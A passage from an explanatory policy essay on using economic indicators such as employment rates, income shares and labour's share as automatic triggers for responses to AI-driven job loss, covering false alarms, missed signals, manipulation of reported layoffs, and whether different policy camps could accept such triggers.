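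A better indicator would be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. It falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they look for new ones, and the ageing of the population affects it much less than it affects overall participation. Since the evidence of harm so far concerns people in their early twenties, the law would also need a separate threshold for them.

A trigger based on employment or unemployment would not activate in the scenario where inequality rises but nobody loses a job, so a government would need an income measure, such as the share going to the top fifth. Some policies are useful in only one scenario. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government might encourage earlier retirement if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, but this would be a mistake if new jobs were appearing.

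### False alarms, missed signals and manipulation

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a trigger. In the invented example, responding after 50 units of harm have occurred has an expected cost of 24. If the trigger also fired in 30% of the futures without disruption, unnecessary spending would add 6.3 (0.7 × 0.3 × 30), and the total of 30.3 would be slightly worse than acting now or never acting.

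A well-known recession indicator gave a false alarm in 2024. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The rate crossed that threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed. Congress had never adopted the proposal, but if it had, the payments, which Sahm set at 0.7% of GDP, would have cost roughly $200 billion.

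Frequent checks of a noisy figure make false alarms more likely. If officials tested every month for a fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, using 90% confidence, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Requiring the fall to last for three months would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

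A trigger can also miss the people it is meant to help. The Current Population Survey records unemployed people under their most recent occupation. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer because of AI. If the graduate last worked in a café, the survey would record an unemployed café worker, and the unemployment rate for programmers wouldn't change. Atkinson and Yamco also estimate that even if the whole decline in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had turned into unemployment, it would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate between November 2022 and September 2025.

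Employers could easily manipulate a policy trigger based on the layoffs they attribute to AI. In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state labour department to add a checkbox for AI to its mass-layoff notices, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. A company might tick the box to make layoffs easier on its workers if doing so gave them extra benefits, but it would probably leave the box blank if ticking it led to a tax.

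The reported number can change even without such incentives. Andy Challenger suggests in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* that companies might be growing less reluctant to blame AI as executives try to justify their AI spending to shareholders.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by helping displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a proposal to expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, including those who can't prove that AI took their jobs. Employers would then have less reason to misreport the cause, and officials wouldn't need to wait for researchers to establish it. The expansion could be triggered by national employment figures, which companies can't easily manipulate. A government that wanted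 to avoid paying might still pressure the statistical agency, and President Trump's dismissal of the BLS commissioner makes that a realistic concern.

### Whether each side could accept a trigger

People who want evidence first could accept a trigger because it makes everyone decide in advance which finding would justify which policy, or reject it because nobody yet knows which indicators to trust. Sarma and colleagues have similar doubts about automatic "trip wires" for AI capabilities. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult tests without a dramatic change in policy, and that people disagree about what such milestones mean. They would use capability indicators to prompt a reassessment instead of an automatic response.

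They are more comfortable tying economic policies to observed effects such as job losses and lower wages, as long as governments prepare first. Improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a trigger would achieve little if the programme had not been set up. A reasonable compromise would be to start an official review when AI's capabilities rise and to start payments when employment falls.

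Supporters of steering AI now could accept a trigger for income support but have good reasons to reject it as a substitute. By the time employment falls, companies may have reorganised work around replacing people. Dynan and colleagues add that if the gains go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, waiting for proof could make some policies impossible, because those owners would have become more powerful.

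A trigger for steering would therefore need an earlier indicator. One option is to cut payroll taxes when labour's share of output falls below a set level, which would make hiring cheaper relative to automation. But the share is already at a record low, so a threshold set at the previous low would have triggered the tax cut whether or not AI caused the decline.

A trigger should appeal most to people who want to wait, because the government does nothing until a problem appears. McAfee wants governments to be able to respond quickly, which a trigger would help them do. Mani Basharzad wants them to do nothing without clear evidence of widespread economic harm, and a threshold would define what counts as clear evidence. John Cochrane could object that legislators would still be choosing a remedy before they understood the problem. That objection is strong against automatic restrictions on AI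 but weak against longer unemployment benefits. People who want to wait but reject every threshold need another way to decide when to act.
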